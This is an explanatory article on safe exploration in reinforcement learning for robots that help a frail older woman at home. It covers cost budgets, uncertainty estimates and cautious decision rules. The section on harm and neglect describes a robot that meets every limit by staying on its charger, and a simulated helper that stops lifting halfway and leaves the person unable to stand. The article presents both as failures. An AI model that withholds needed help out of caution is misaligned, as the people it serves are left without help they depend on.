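# Caution and Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning: How Uncertainty Estimates Guide Robots That Work Among People

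## Learning by trial and error around people

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns from the results of its own behaviour. The agent tries an action, receives a number that scores the outcome, and over many trials shifts towards the actions that scored well, without being shown the right one. Programs have learned to play board games and cool data centres this way, and robots have learned to walk.

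A bad trial in a video game means losing a few points, but a robot learning in a home can knock someone over, and an older person who breaks a hip may never walk again. Safe exploration means learning by trial while keeping such harm below a set limit during the learning as well as afterward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists it as one of five practical research problems and gives the example of a cleaning robot that should experiment with mopping strategies but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

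A robot might work in the home of an older woman who is unsteady on her feet. It fetches her glasses and pills, walks beside her to the kitchen, and supports her with its arm when she gets up from her chair. It learned part of this in a simulator, but it has to learn the rest with her because no simulator included her chair, her rugs or her way of standing up.

### What robots in such homes do now

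The robot is hypothetical, and the machines now in older people's homes do much less. In Durham, New Hampshire, a wheeled Stretch 4 robot run by a university laboratory rolls into a couple's living room several times a day. It plays exercise videos on its screen and reminds the husband, who has dementia, to eat lunch and drink water, according to ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026). Apart from robot vacuum cleaners, the closest thing many older adults have to such a robot is a speaker with a voice assistant or a tabletop companion. In one district of Hefei, in eastern China, the technology in the homes of more than 600 older people living alone consists largely of door sensors and smoke detectors, which raise about a dozen alerts a day, according to Xinhua's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026). When some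 Chinese companion robots detect a fall, they drive to the person, open a video call and summon help. Robots that physically support people as they stand up and walk are also in daily use, but in care institutions, as CCTV News' *一键呼叫、助餐助浴、康复机器人 老人最期盼的居家养老这样落地* (2026) reports.

Yet physical support is much of what people want. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports two Korean surveys. Of 104 people aged 65 and over, 30.8 per cent wanted help getting to the bathroom at night, though 31.7 per cent disliked the thought of a robot touching their body. Among 115 nursing-home workers, the most popular function, at 39.1 per cent, was walking with a person and preventing falls.

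Robots are quickly getting better at housework. In September 2026 Figure AI published a trial of its robots in 30 homes not used in their training. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and completed about 56 per cent of the tasks in full. People's Daily Overseas Edition's *居家机器人，何时进家门？* (2026), which relays the figure, adds that older people, children and pets may enter a home robot's working area at any moment. A dropped towel matters little, but the same error rate would be unacceptable in a robot supporting a person. Even a robot that acts as intended 99 per cent of the time would make 100 mistakes a day if it made 10,000 movements a day, as Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate in *What “Safe Robot” Means*.

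### The robot's task as a Markov decision process

To reason precisely about such mistakes, researchers usually model the robot's task as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives the standard definition. At each moment the world is in some state s, which includes where the robot stands, where the woman is, and how much of her weight rests on the robot's arm. The robot takes an action a, such as raising its arm a little or stepping back. The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the robot receives a reward r(s, a), a number that is high when, say, the woman has reached the kitchen. A policy π is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state, and the choice may be random. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, such as one morning's walk to the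 kitchen.

The robot's aim is a policy with a high expected total of rewards:

J_r(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here E is the average over all possible random outcomes, t counts the steps, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

The term "Markov" means that the model assumes the next state depends only on the present state and action. How well this assumption holds depends on what the designers include in the state. If the woman took a new blood-pressure tablet an hour ago and the state leaves this out, two mornings that look identical to the robot can end quite differently.

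The robot could compute a good policy without touching anybody if it had the probabilities P, but it does not have them. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that more data could supply, and a robot ordinarily gets that data by acting.

### Why the robot has to explore

Suppose the robot has found one tolerable way to help the woman up, a slow pull from the front. Standing at her side with a hand under her forearm might suit her better, or it might tip her over. The robot will never find out if it always repeats its best method so far. It has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know so that it can learn from them.

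The simplest method of exploration is epsilon-greedy, which takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random action with a small probability ε. This is dangerous when the robot is handling a frail person. A robot that chooses ten times a second among four actions (hold, raise, lower, let go) makes 80 choices while lifting a patient's hand for eight seconds. If ε is 5 per cent, each choice has a 1.25 per cent chance of being a random "let go", and the chance of at least one release during the lift is 1 − 0.9875⁸⁰, or about 63 per cent. Even if the robot had learned how to lift the hand properly, it would still drop it in most lifts.

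A more sophisticated exploration rule may be no safer than acting at random. The R-max algorithm treats unexplored actions as excellent until experience corrects it, which would draw the robot towards things it has never done to the person it works with. Amodei and colleagues observe that neither random exploration nor R-max tries to avoid danger, and that exploration which follows a coherent plan could do more damage than random movements, since the agent carries a bad plan through. Many robots learn without a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from each action. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) point out in *A human-centered safe robot reinforcement learning framework with interactive behaviors* that these robots cannot avoid a destructive action unless they have already tried that action or a similar one.

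Conventional reinforcement learning algorithms assume ergodicity, which means that from any state, some policy will eventually lead to any other state, so no mistake is permanent. Wachi and colleagues note that this assumption fails in many practical applications because an agent cannot recover on its own after a catastrophic action. If a home robot causes someone to break a hip, for example, the robot cannot undo the injury.

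### A budget for harm

A designer's first thought may be to give falls a large negative reward. Harm and usefulness then share one scale, and enough fetched cups of tea will outweigh a fall. The more common approach keeps a second number, the cost c(s, a), which measures harm separately. Its expected total J_c(π) has the same form as J_r(π), with c in place of r, and the designer sets a budget d. The problem becomes:

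maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

A Markov decision process with such a limit is called a constrained Markov decision process. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) adopts this form on the grounds that separating cost from reward prevents an agent from reaching a high reward by harmful means. Many algorithms, however, add the cost back into the objective with a weight λ, which they increase when the estimated average cost exceeds the limit d. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) reports that, with neural networks, this procedure does not guarantee that even the average cost stays within the limit. The procedure also increases the weight in response to costs that are already too high, which in the woman's case means in response to injuries.

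The formula doesn't specify when the limit has to hold. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that standard reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee safety during training or after deployment, and that the usual constrained methods generally don't guarantee staying within their limits throughout learning. Such a method can still look good if only its final policy is examined. *SHAPO* (2026) distinguishes the expected cost of the last policy, J_c(π_last), from the cost accumulated over every policy the agent used before reaching it. Suppose that over 200 mornings of practice, the robot lets the woman fall on six of the first forty and never again. Its last policy may be excellent, but the accumulated cost still includes her six falls.

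Safe exploration covers every morning, including those when the robot is still learning. If πₙ is the policy in use during episode n, Wendl and colleagues require J_c(πₙ) ≤ d for every n. They set no such limit on lost reward in any single episode. The robot may be slow or clumsy while it learns, as long as its total shortfall against the best possible policy (the "regret") stays small. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, set a stricter requirement. Every intermediate policy must keep every state within its limits, and the agent may not avoid a violation by ending a trial early. Likewise, a robot cannot simply end the trial when a woman is halfway out of her chair.

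For some tasks, a robot can make its mistakes in a simulator, where nobody can fall. Mestres and colleagues trained policies in simulation and ran them, without further learning, on a humanoid robot and a small drone. Yang and colleagues say that a good enough simulator, or enough recorded data, removes the need for safe exploration. But they add that perfect simulators are rarely available for robots, because the physics is complex and data for a particular task are scarce. A simulator for this robot would need to model one woman's balance and how she reacts when a machine takes her arm. Training in simulation can make the robot's first morning in her home far less dangerous, but the robot will almost certainly still have things to learn there.

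### What an average permits

Even a limit that holds for every policy from the first day limits only the average cost. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* gives a simple example. A policy incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, so it meets a budget of 25, although one episode in ten costs four times the budget. If a cost of 100 stands for a bad fall, the robot may drop the woman one morning in ten. The budget would allow even more falls, up to one episode in four. In general, if a fall has cost C and nothing else has a cost, a budget of d allows falls in a share d/C of episodes.

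A smaller budget lowers the rate of failures but still allows what *SteinGate* (2026) describes as balancing rare catastrophic failures against a large number of safe runs. The alternative is to set a limit for each state the robot passes through. In the strictest version that Wachi and colleagues list, the cost at every step must stay below a threshold with probability 1. Under that rule, a fall is never allowed, no matter how many mornings pass without one.

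The rule is hard to keep when chance plays a part. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) calls strict satisfaction at every step impractical in a random environment, because the cost of a step may have no upper bound. The woman's knee can give way whatever the robot does. Researchers therefore often require only that the whole episode stay inside a set of safe states with probability at least 1 − δ. This permits rare harm, with a probability of up to δ that the designer has to specify. The requirement also ignores severity, so a one-second stumble counts the same as an hour on the floor.

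Mestres and colleagues stress that this limit on the probability of harm is not equivalent to the limit on average cost, though one can imply the other. Let the cost be 1 for each step in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Every episode that contains any harm adds at least 1 to the total cost, so the probability of harm can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. A budget of 0.001 on that number guarantees that at most one morning in a thousand goes wrong. But a policy can meet the same limit on probability and still exceed the budget. Suppose the woman falls on one morning in a thousand and then spends an hour on the floor, which at ten steps a second is 36,000 steps. The probability of harm is 0.001, but the expected number of unsafe steps is 36. Rejecting this policy is right if the hour on the floor matters in addition to the fall, as it plainly does for an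 older person.

### Harm and neglect

If the cost counts only what the robot's own movements cause, such as pulling someone over, a robot that never leaves its charger has a cost of zero and satisfies every limit described so far. Meanwhile, the woman gets up alone at night, or stays in her chair and misses lunch. A designer can make the cost count every fall, including those she has by herself, so that an idle robot also has a cost when she falls. The missed lunch will still only lower the reward, and limits on the cost don't prevent that.

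The robot can therefore fail her by harming her or by leaving her without help, and both failures have occurred in simulations. In *Learning to Assist* (2026), simulated helpers learned to raise a person from the ground by imitating recorded movements. One version, which lacked a reward for supportive contact, followed the noisy recording of the hands too closely, pressed down on the person from above and caused a fall. *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (2026) describes a simulated robot that helped a person move from sitting to standing. When the researchers made it stop lifting once its hands had reached a height of one metre, the person failed to stand in all 60 attempts. This simulated person could not rise at all unaided, and a stronger one might have finished the movement or sat back down. But when someone depends wholly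 on the robot, stopping halfway through a lift, even out of caution, both withdraws help and puts her in danger.

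## How an agent can tell that a state is unfamiliar

A robot that cannot safely stop halfway through a lift must determine before it starts whether its past data are enough to predict the outcome. In an unfamiliar state, the data are consistent with several quite different outcomes. The robot needs a number, computed from its models and data, that is large in unfamiliar states and small elsewhere. Several methods compute such a number, but all of them can give a small value in a state where the robot's predictions are badly wrong.

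### Chance and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of P(s′ | s, a), the distribution of the next state. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, explains that this uncertainty remains even when the distribution is known perfectly. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about P itself. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the two with a self-driving car. The same engine force produces a slightly different speed each time, and that variation is aleatoric. If the engineers know only that the car weighs between 950 and 1,050 kilograms, their uncertainty about its mass is epistemic, and they can reduce it by weighing the car.

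Suppose a woman's walk varies from day to day, and after 200 mornings a robot has found that her steps average 40 cm with a standard deviation of 6 cm. The average is known to within about 0.4 cm. Another 200 mornings would improve that to 0.3 cm but leave the 6 cm variation unchanged, so this variation is aleatoric. If her brother then visits and the robot has never seen him walk, it has no grounds for predicting steps of 55 cm rather than 30 cm, even though he may be far more regular than she is, with every step close to 55 cm. The robot's uncertainty about him is epistemic, and ten minutes of watching him would remove most of it.

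The robot also doesn't know how much the brother's steps vary. Badings and colleagues describe such cases as mixtures, in which the agent is ignorant of the size of the chance element itself. The boundary between chance and ignorance can also move. If the woman walks badly after a bad night, a sensor that records her sleep could make part of the variation in her steps predictable. If sleep accounted for 20 of the 36 square centimetres of variance, the remaining standard deviation would be 4 cm. When the sensor is first installed, however, the robot has no data linking sleep to steps, so this part of the variation is something it could learn but hasn't yet. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point with a coin toss, which is pure chance until someone measures the coin's physical state.

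Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds contradictions in the usual distinction and proposes a replacement. For a robot with a fixed set of sensors, the distinction is still useful because it shows whether more experience of the same kind would improve the robot's predictions.

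### New wallpaper and a waxed floor

An observation can be new to a robot even when the robot can still predict what its actions will do. Suppose a robot helps a woman stand up, and she has her living room repapered. The camera images will differ from any the robot has recorded, but a pull on her arm will have the same effect as before, so the data from earlier lifts still apply. If the robot stopped because of the new wallpaper, it would withhold help for no reason.

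*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) separates two situations that earlier work had often treated as one. An agent may reach a state that it met too seldom in training, or it may recognise every state while the transition probabilities have changed. The second situation is more dangerous because the change can be invisible. A waxed floor, for example, can look just as it did yesterday, and a robot's policy can be confident and wrong because it was trained under different physics.

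Engineers usually call the task of spotting unfamiliar states out-of-distribution detection, because the aim is to detect inputs that do not come from the distribution behind the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the popular detectors measure something else. Some measure uncertainty, which can also be high for an ordinary but ambiguous input, and others measure distance from the training data, which can be large even when the input is harmless. This confusion affects robots that work from camera images. In one simulated task, Khan and Šiljak (2026) found in *Nothing to Disagree About* that a change of lighting raised the uncertainty estimate while a slippery floor lowered it.

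### Gaussian process regression

The estimator with the clearest mathematics is Gaussian process regression, which predicts an outcome from its similarity to past cases. Write z for a state and action together. The designer supplies a prior mean μ(z), which is the prediction before any data, and a kernel k(z, z′), which expresses how much an outcome at z reveals about the outcome at z′. The kernel is large for similar cases and close to zero for dissimilar ones. After the robot has collected outcomes y at known points, the prediction and its variance are, in the form that Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use:

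μₙ(z) = μ(z) + k(z)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − μ)

σₙ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(z)

Here k(z) lists the similarity of the new case to each past case, K holds the similarities among the past cases, σ² is the variance of the noise in each outcome, I is the identity matrix, and the μ in the last bracket lists the prior means at the past cases. The first formula starts from the prior mean and corrects it using its errors in similar past cases. The second starts from the prior variance and subtracts the part that similar past cases account for.

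With a single past case, both formulas reduce to ordinary fractions. Suppose the robot uses seat height to predict how far the woman leans forward as she gets up. Before any data, it expects 30 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 cm. The kernel for seat heights z and z′ is 100 × exp(−(z − z′)²/50), so similarity fades over a few centimetres. She rises once from a 45 cm chair and leans 36 cm. For the same chair, the robot's prediction moves 100/104 of the way from 30 to 36 cm, to 35.8 cm, and its standard deviation falls from 10 to 2.0 cm. For a 50 cm chair, the kernel is 60.7, the prediction is 33.5 cm and the standard deviation is 8.0 cm. For a 60 cm bar stool, the kernel is only 1.1, so the prediction and standard deviation stay almost at their starting values of 30 cm and 10 cm.

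An estimate of ignorance should behave this way, and the behavior follows from the algebra. But the formula for the variance does not include the outcomes y. With a fixed kernel, the variance depends on where the robot has measured, not on what it found there. If the woman had leaned 70 cm instead of 36 cm, the robot would report the same standard deviation of 2.0 for that chair.

Gaussian processes can also come with a guarantee. Vignola and colleagues rely on a known result that holds when the noise is Gaussian and the true outcome differs from the prior mean by a function whose norm, a measure of its size and roughness, stays below a known bound B. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is then at most βₙσₙ(z) for every z and in every episode at once, where

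βₙ = B + √(2(γ + 1 + ln(d/δ)))

In this formula, d is the number of state coordinates and γ is the most information the data gathered so far could have contained. With B = 2, γ = 10, six coordinates and δ = 0.05, β is about 7.6. This makes the guaranteed band nearly four times as wide as the two standard deviations that engineers often use, and the guarantee holds only if the designer was right about B and the kernel. The matrix K is also a practical obstacle because it has a row for every past case. An hour of movement at ten steps a second would give it 36,000 rows, which is one reason why robots with rich sensors mostly use neural networks instead.

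### Ensembles

A neural network trained in the ordinary way gives a prediction but no estimate of its epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data. The usual remedy is to train an ensemble of networks, each starting from different random weights and trained on the data in a different order. Training pushes the networks towards the same answer where data are plentiful, but they extrapolate differently where data are scarce, so the spread of their answers serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

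Suppose five models predict how far the robot will be from a person after its next movement. In a familiar room they predict 50, 51, 49, 50 and 50 cm. The mean is 50 and the deviations from it are 0, 1, −1, 0 and 0, so the variance is 2/5 = 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.6 cm. In an unfamiliar room they predict 50, 62, 35, 44 and 59 cm. The mean is again 50, but the squared deviations add up to 486, so the variance is 97.2 and the standard deviation is 9.9 cm. A robot that used only the average would treat the two rooms alike, although in the unfamiliar one, one model predicts that it will end up 35 cm from the person.

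Each network can also report a variance of its own, as an estimate of the chance in the outcome. For M networks with means μₘ and variances σₘ², Gillis and Trappenberg give the total as

total variance = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

where μ̄ is the average of the means. The first term is the aleatoric part and the second the epistemic part. If every model in the example reports a standard deviation of 3 cm, the total variance is 9 + 0.4 in the familiar room and 9 + 97.2 in the strange one. Nearly all the uncertainty in the familiar room is chance, and practice would hardly reduce it. In the strange room nearly all of it is ignorance.

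Suppose the floor of a third room has just been waxed. The five models predict that the robot will stop 50, 50, 51, 49 and 50 cm from the person, with a standard deviation of 0.6 cm, but it slides to within 30 cm. The error is more than thirty times the standard deviation. The predictions are close together because all five models were trained on the same carpets and none has friction as an input. Training fifty models would not help, since they would all lack that input.

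Even when the inputs contain the necessary information, an ensemble's networks may make similar predictions. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which tests ensembles that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated members give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate. A more basic limitation is that the members of a standard ensemble differ only through randomness in training, so their spread leaves out the uncertainty due to which data happened to be collected, according to *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025). In the tasks that paper examines, the omitted uncertainty appears to be smaller than the part the spread captures.

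Gillis and Trappenberg's survey still treats ensembles of separately trained networks as the standard for judging other methods, largely because of their results on image-classification benchmarks. Those results may not carry over fully to other problems. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested networks that process data arranged as graphs, such as road maps and molecules. On image tasks, an ensemble typically assigns about 20 per cent more likelihood to the correct answers than a single network does. On graphs, the gain was under 1 per cent for classification and mostly about 5 per cent for regression, because the independently trained networks had converged on nearly the same predictions. When predicting traffic speeds, a five-network ensemble scored worse on likelihood than a baseline that gave the same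 average and spread for every road. A Gaussian process scored best, and its uncertainty rose away from the roads with measurements. Vieira and colleagues trace the convergence to the way graph networks average over neighbouring points, so a robot's model of movement may not have the same problem. A designer still needs to measure how much the networks' predictions differ, because training them separately doesn't guarantee that they will.

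### Dropout and distance

Training five networks takes five times as much computation as training one. Monte Carlo dropout gets a spread of predictions from a single network. Dropout was originally a training technique that switches off random units of the network at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. To estimate uncertainty, the designer leaves dropout on after training. The network makes several predictions for the same input, each time with a different random selection of, say, 15 per cent of its hidden units switched off. The mean of these predictions is the answer, and their variance is the estimate of uncertainty.

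Monte Carlo dropout takes little computation, but its variance often fails to reflect a lack of data. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted known curves from 15, 50 or 150 noisy points and left a gap in the middle without data. The uncertainty of a Gaussian process widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, as did that of a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights. The dropout estimate stayed about equally wide everywhere. In a two-dimensional version with a hole in the data, the dropout network made large errors inside the hole, but its variance was the same there as outside. These are toy problems, but a method that misses a gap in one dimension gives little reason to trust it on a state with dozens of coordinates. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling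 Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, cite a proof that dropout estimates also do not narrow as data accumulate. If a robot relies on dropout, its uncertainty might therefore neither fall with practice nor rise when a stranger walks in. Djupskås and colleagues did get sensible uncertainty estimates by combining dropout networks trained from different starting points, but that brings back the extra computation of an ensemble.

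The robot can also skip the predictions and measure how far a new case lies from its past data. The plain distance to the nearest past case is one option. A common alternative is the Mahalanobis distance D, which takes account of how measurements vary together:

D² = (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)

where x is the new case, m is the average of the past cases and Σ is their covariance matrix. Suppose the robot records walking speed and step length, which have a correlation of 0.9 in its data because fast walkers take long steps. A visitor who is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 1.5. Another visitor is equally fast but takes steps 1.5 standard deviations shorter than average, in a hurried shuffle. Neither number is remarkable by itself, yet his distance is 6.7, and the robot should indeed doubt what it has learned about keeping pace with such a person.

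Whether a state registers as unfamiliar depends on which measurements x includes. If x includes the colours in the camera image, new wallpaper puts aFamiliar room far from the states the agent has seen. A waxed floor is at distance zero from an unwaxed one if x leaves out friction. Some recent networks learn their own measurements under a constraint that keeps dissimilar inputs far apart in the network's internal representation. Gillis and Trappenberg rate several of these close to ensembles at detecting strange inputs, with only the computation of a single prediction, but note that the results are sensitive to architecture and training.

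### Ranking errors and sizing them

An uncertainty estimate can correctly identify which of two situations is riskier and still be wrong about how large the errors are. Calibration concerns their size, and an estimate is calibrated if its ranges contain the true value as often as stated. With normally distributed errors, the true value should lie within one standard deviation of the prediction in 68 per cent of cases and within two in 95 per cent.

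An ensemble's disagreement can rank its errors well and still greatly understate their size, as a test on a walking robot shows. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined a published ensemble of five networks that predicts the movements of a four-legged robot from its joint sensors. Over forecasts of up to 100 steps, or two seconds, the ensemble's disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with its errors. But the true value lay within one stated standard deviation only 16 per cent of the time at one step and 4.6 per cent at 100 steps. To reach 68 per cent, Singh had to multiply the spread by 6.6 for one step and by 31 for a hundred. If the spreads of the five models in the example above were also too small by a factor of 6.6, the 0.6 cm in the familiar room should be about 4 cm, and the 9.9 cm in the strange room should be about 65 cm, which is more than the whole predicted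 distance.

Part of the problem was that the five networks shared most of their parameters and the program fed their average prediction back into all of them at every step, so their predictions could not diverge as their errors grew. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose to 33 per cent. The separate estimate of chance failed because of how the program trained each network. It drew a random sample from the network's predicted distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and penalised the squared distance between the sample and the true value y. On average that penalty is (μ − y)² + σ², which is smallest when σ is zero, so training pushed the networks towards predicting that nothing happens by chance.

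Rescaling the spread separately for each forecast length corrected the published ensemble's one-standard-deviation ranges. The two-standard-deviation ranges still contained the true value only 84 per cent of the time at 100 steps, because large errors were more common than in a normal distribution. This remaining fault is more serious than the one corrected, because large errors are the ones that injure people. Singh's data come from one robot with one gait on flat ground, so the exact scaling factors will not carry over to other machines. The test does show that a high correlation between ensemble disagreement and error is no evidence that a stated margin of 5 cm is accurate.

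Good calibration alone also does not show that an uncertainty estimate will signal unfamiliar states. If the distance to a person is within 12 cm of 50 cm in 68 per cent of recorded cases, a model that always predicts "50 cm, give or take 12" is calibrated at one standard deviation, but it will never signal anything because its estimate never changes. The estimated range also needs to be wider where the robot is less accurate. Even then, calibration measured in familiar rooms may not hold in unfamiliar ones. Gillis and Trappenberg note that correcting a model's confidence after training improves calibration on data like the training data but can leave the model confidently wrong elsewhere.

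### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any of these estimates into ranges that contain the true value at a guaranteed rate, without assuming that errors follow a normal distribution. The designer holds some cases out of training and scores each one, for example by the size of its prediction error. With n scores sorted from smallest to largest and a tolerated failure rate α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 99 scores and a 95 per cent target, this is 100 × 0.95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 7 cm and the robot predicts a distance of 50 cm, the range runs from 43 to 57 cm.

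If the new case is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and in 95 of those places it does not exceed the threshold. Including the new case in the count matters when data are few. With 20 calibration cases, taking the 19th smallest score as the threshold, because 19 is 95 per cent of 20, gives coverage of only 19/21, or about 90 per cent. With fewer than 19 cases, no finite threshold can guarantee 95 per cent.

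A fixed margin of 7 cm makes no use of the ensemble's good ranking. The designer can instead use the error divided by the ensemble's standard deviation as the score. If the 95th smallest of these ratios is 8, the range is plus or minus 5 cm in the familiar room and plus or minus 79 cm in the strange one. On the waxed floor, where the five models agree, the range is again plus or minus 5 cm, but the true error is 20 cm.

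The guarantee never covered the waxed floor, so it has not failed there. It requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution would be the same in any order. Errors recorded on carpet and an error on wax are not exchangeable. Also, 99 moments from a single morning do not count as 99 cases, because neighbouring moments resemble each other. Singh points out that for a walking robot each case has to be a whole episode. The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If the robot spends nine tenths of its work walking beside the woman and one tenth helping her up, coverage of 98 per cent while walking and 68 per cent while lifting still averages 95 per cent.

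The range is least trustworthy in an unfamiliar state. The threshold is still useful as an alarm, since a score far above it suggests that the new case is unlike the old ones. Prashant and colleagues use an ensemble of networks to reconstruct each transition after it occurs, and their detector raises an alarm if no network's error is below the calibrated threshold. This check can detect a waxed floor that the earlier prediction missed, but only after the robot has begun to slide.

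A detector that checks ten times a second and wrongly raises an alarm in 5 per cent of ordinary moments would give a false alarm every two seconds on average. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, therefore sets its threshold from the largest deviation in each whole calibration run, so that the false alarm rate applies to runs and not to moments. Its designers treat that rate as approximate because they leave out the correction for small samples. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) also calibrates on successful runs, and proves a limit on how often its detector flags a new successful run as a failure. That limit covers only false alarms, and measuring how often the detector fails to warn of a fall would require recordings of falls.

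## What it means for a learned agent to act cautiously

A robot that detects an unfamiliar state still has to choose what to do there. Suppose a woman gets up from a new, lower chair and sways a little. The robot can steady her by the arm, or it can wait and ask whether she wants help. It has five models of what would follow. In four of them, steadying her helps, with values of 4, 3, 3 and 2. In the fifth, she pulls away and loses her balance, and the value is −6. Waiting and asking has a value of 0.5 in all five.

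The average value of taking her arm is 1.2, so a robot that goes by the average takes it, while a cautious robot waits. Caution means preferring an action whose result is acceptable under all or nearly all plausible accounts of the world. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) defines it in much the same way, as aversion to the risk that comes from the epistemic uncertainty left after training. The paper starts from what people do in unfamiliar surroundings. They seek supervision, prefer the option they are sure of when two look equally good, and avoid places where a mistake would have serious consequences.

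The phrase "nearly every one" does not give an exact number, so someone has to decide how many of the five models may predict a fall before the robot holds back.

### The worst k of N models

Chen and Bowling (2012), in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, turned that decision into two settings, k and N. The agent draws N models at random from its belief, works out how well a policy does in each, and averages that policy's k worst results. It then looks for the policy with the highest such average over many draws. If the draw is the five models above, the choice depends on k as follows.

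| k | Steady her by the arm | Wait and ask | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 0.5 | wait |
| 2 | −2 | 0.5 | wait |
| 3 | −0.33 | 0.5 | wait |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | tie |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | steady her |

When k equals N, the rule is the ordinary average. When k is 1 and N is large, it comes close to planning only for the worst case, which Chen and Bowling consider too conservative because it ignores how likely that case is. One absurd model among a thousand would determine every decision. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same criticism of robust reinforcement learning in general. Data cannot determine the right k, because the choice depends on how much ordinary usefulness the designer will give up for protection against the bad models.

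The k-of-N rule, which draws N models at random and plans for the worst k, approximates conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that averages over a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst fifth. For a fixed ratio k/N, the approximation improves as N grows, so 10-of-50 is closer than 1-of-5 to the average over the worst fifth. A random draw of five misses the worst fifth of models with probability 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, and the rule then plans for a milder model. Only 67 per cent of the weight in 1-of-5 therefore falls on the worst fifth, against about 89 per cent in 10-of-50 and all of it in conditional value at risk. In a simulation of insulin dosing, Chen and Bowling found that the 10-of-50 policy did slightly better than the 1-of-5 policy in the worst fifth of the sampled patient models and worse in the others.

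To find such a policy, Mohammedalamen and colleagues use a procedure from game theory called counterfactual regret minimisation. Each round draws N models and selects the k worst for the current policy. It then computes each action's regret, which is the amount by which the action's reward exceeds the policy's under the average of those k models, and shifts probability towards actions whose total regret so far is positive. Suppose k is 2 and the robot begins by choosing between its two actions at random. The two worst models give 2 and −6 to taking her arm. On average, taking her arm scores −2 and waiting scores 0.5, so the random policy scores −0.75 and waiting has a regret of 1.25. The robot therefore waits in the next round. The guaranteed limit on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

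The best policy under this kind of rule is sometimes random. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an example with uncertain rewards in which the optimal policy is a coin toss. The robot could face a similar choice if the woman's left shoulder were sore in one model and her right in the other, so that lifting from either side was worth 4 in one model and −4 in the other. Each side has a worst case of −4, while choosing between them by coin toss averages 0 in both models. The woman still has an even chance of being hurt. The toss replaces the robot's uncertainty about which shoulder is sore with chance, and the k-of-N rule does not penalize risk that comes from chance.

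### Chance, constraints and inaction

An agent can be averse to chance without being cautious, and the other way round. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, write the two attitudes side by side. With ρ for a risk measure such as conditional value at risk, they are:

aversion to chance: maximise ρ( Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ), with P known

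aversion to ignorance: maximise ρ( E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] ), with P uncertain

In the first line, ρ accounts for the spread of outcomes when the agent knows the probabilities. In the second, the expectation E averages out that spread within each model, so ρ accounts only for differences between the models. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, make the same distinction and argue that ignorance matters more for tasks such as driving, where the machinery is nearly deterministic and most of the uncertainty is about the surroundings.

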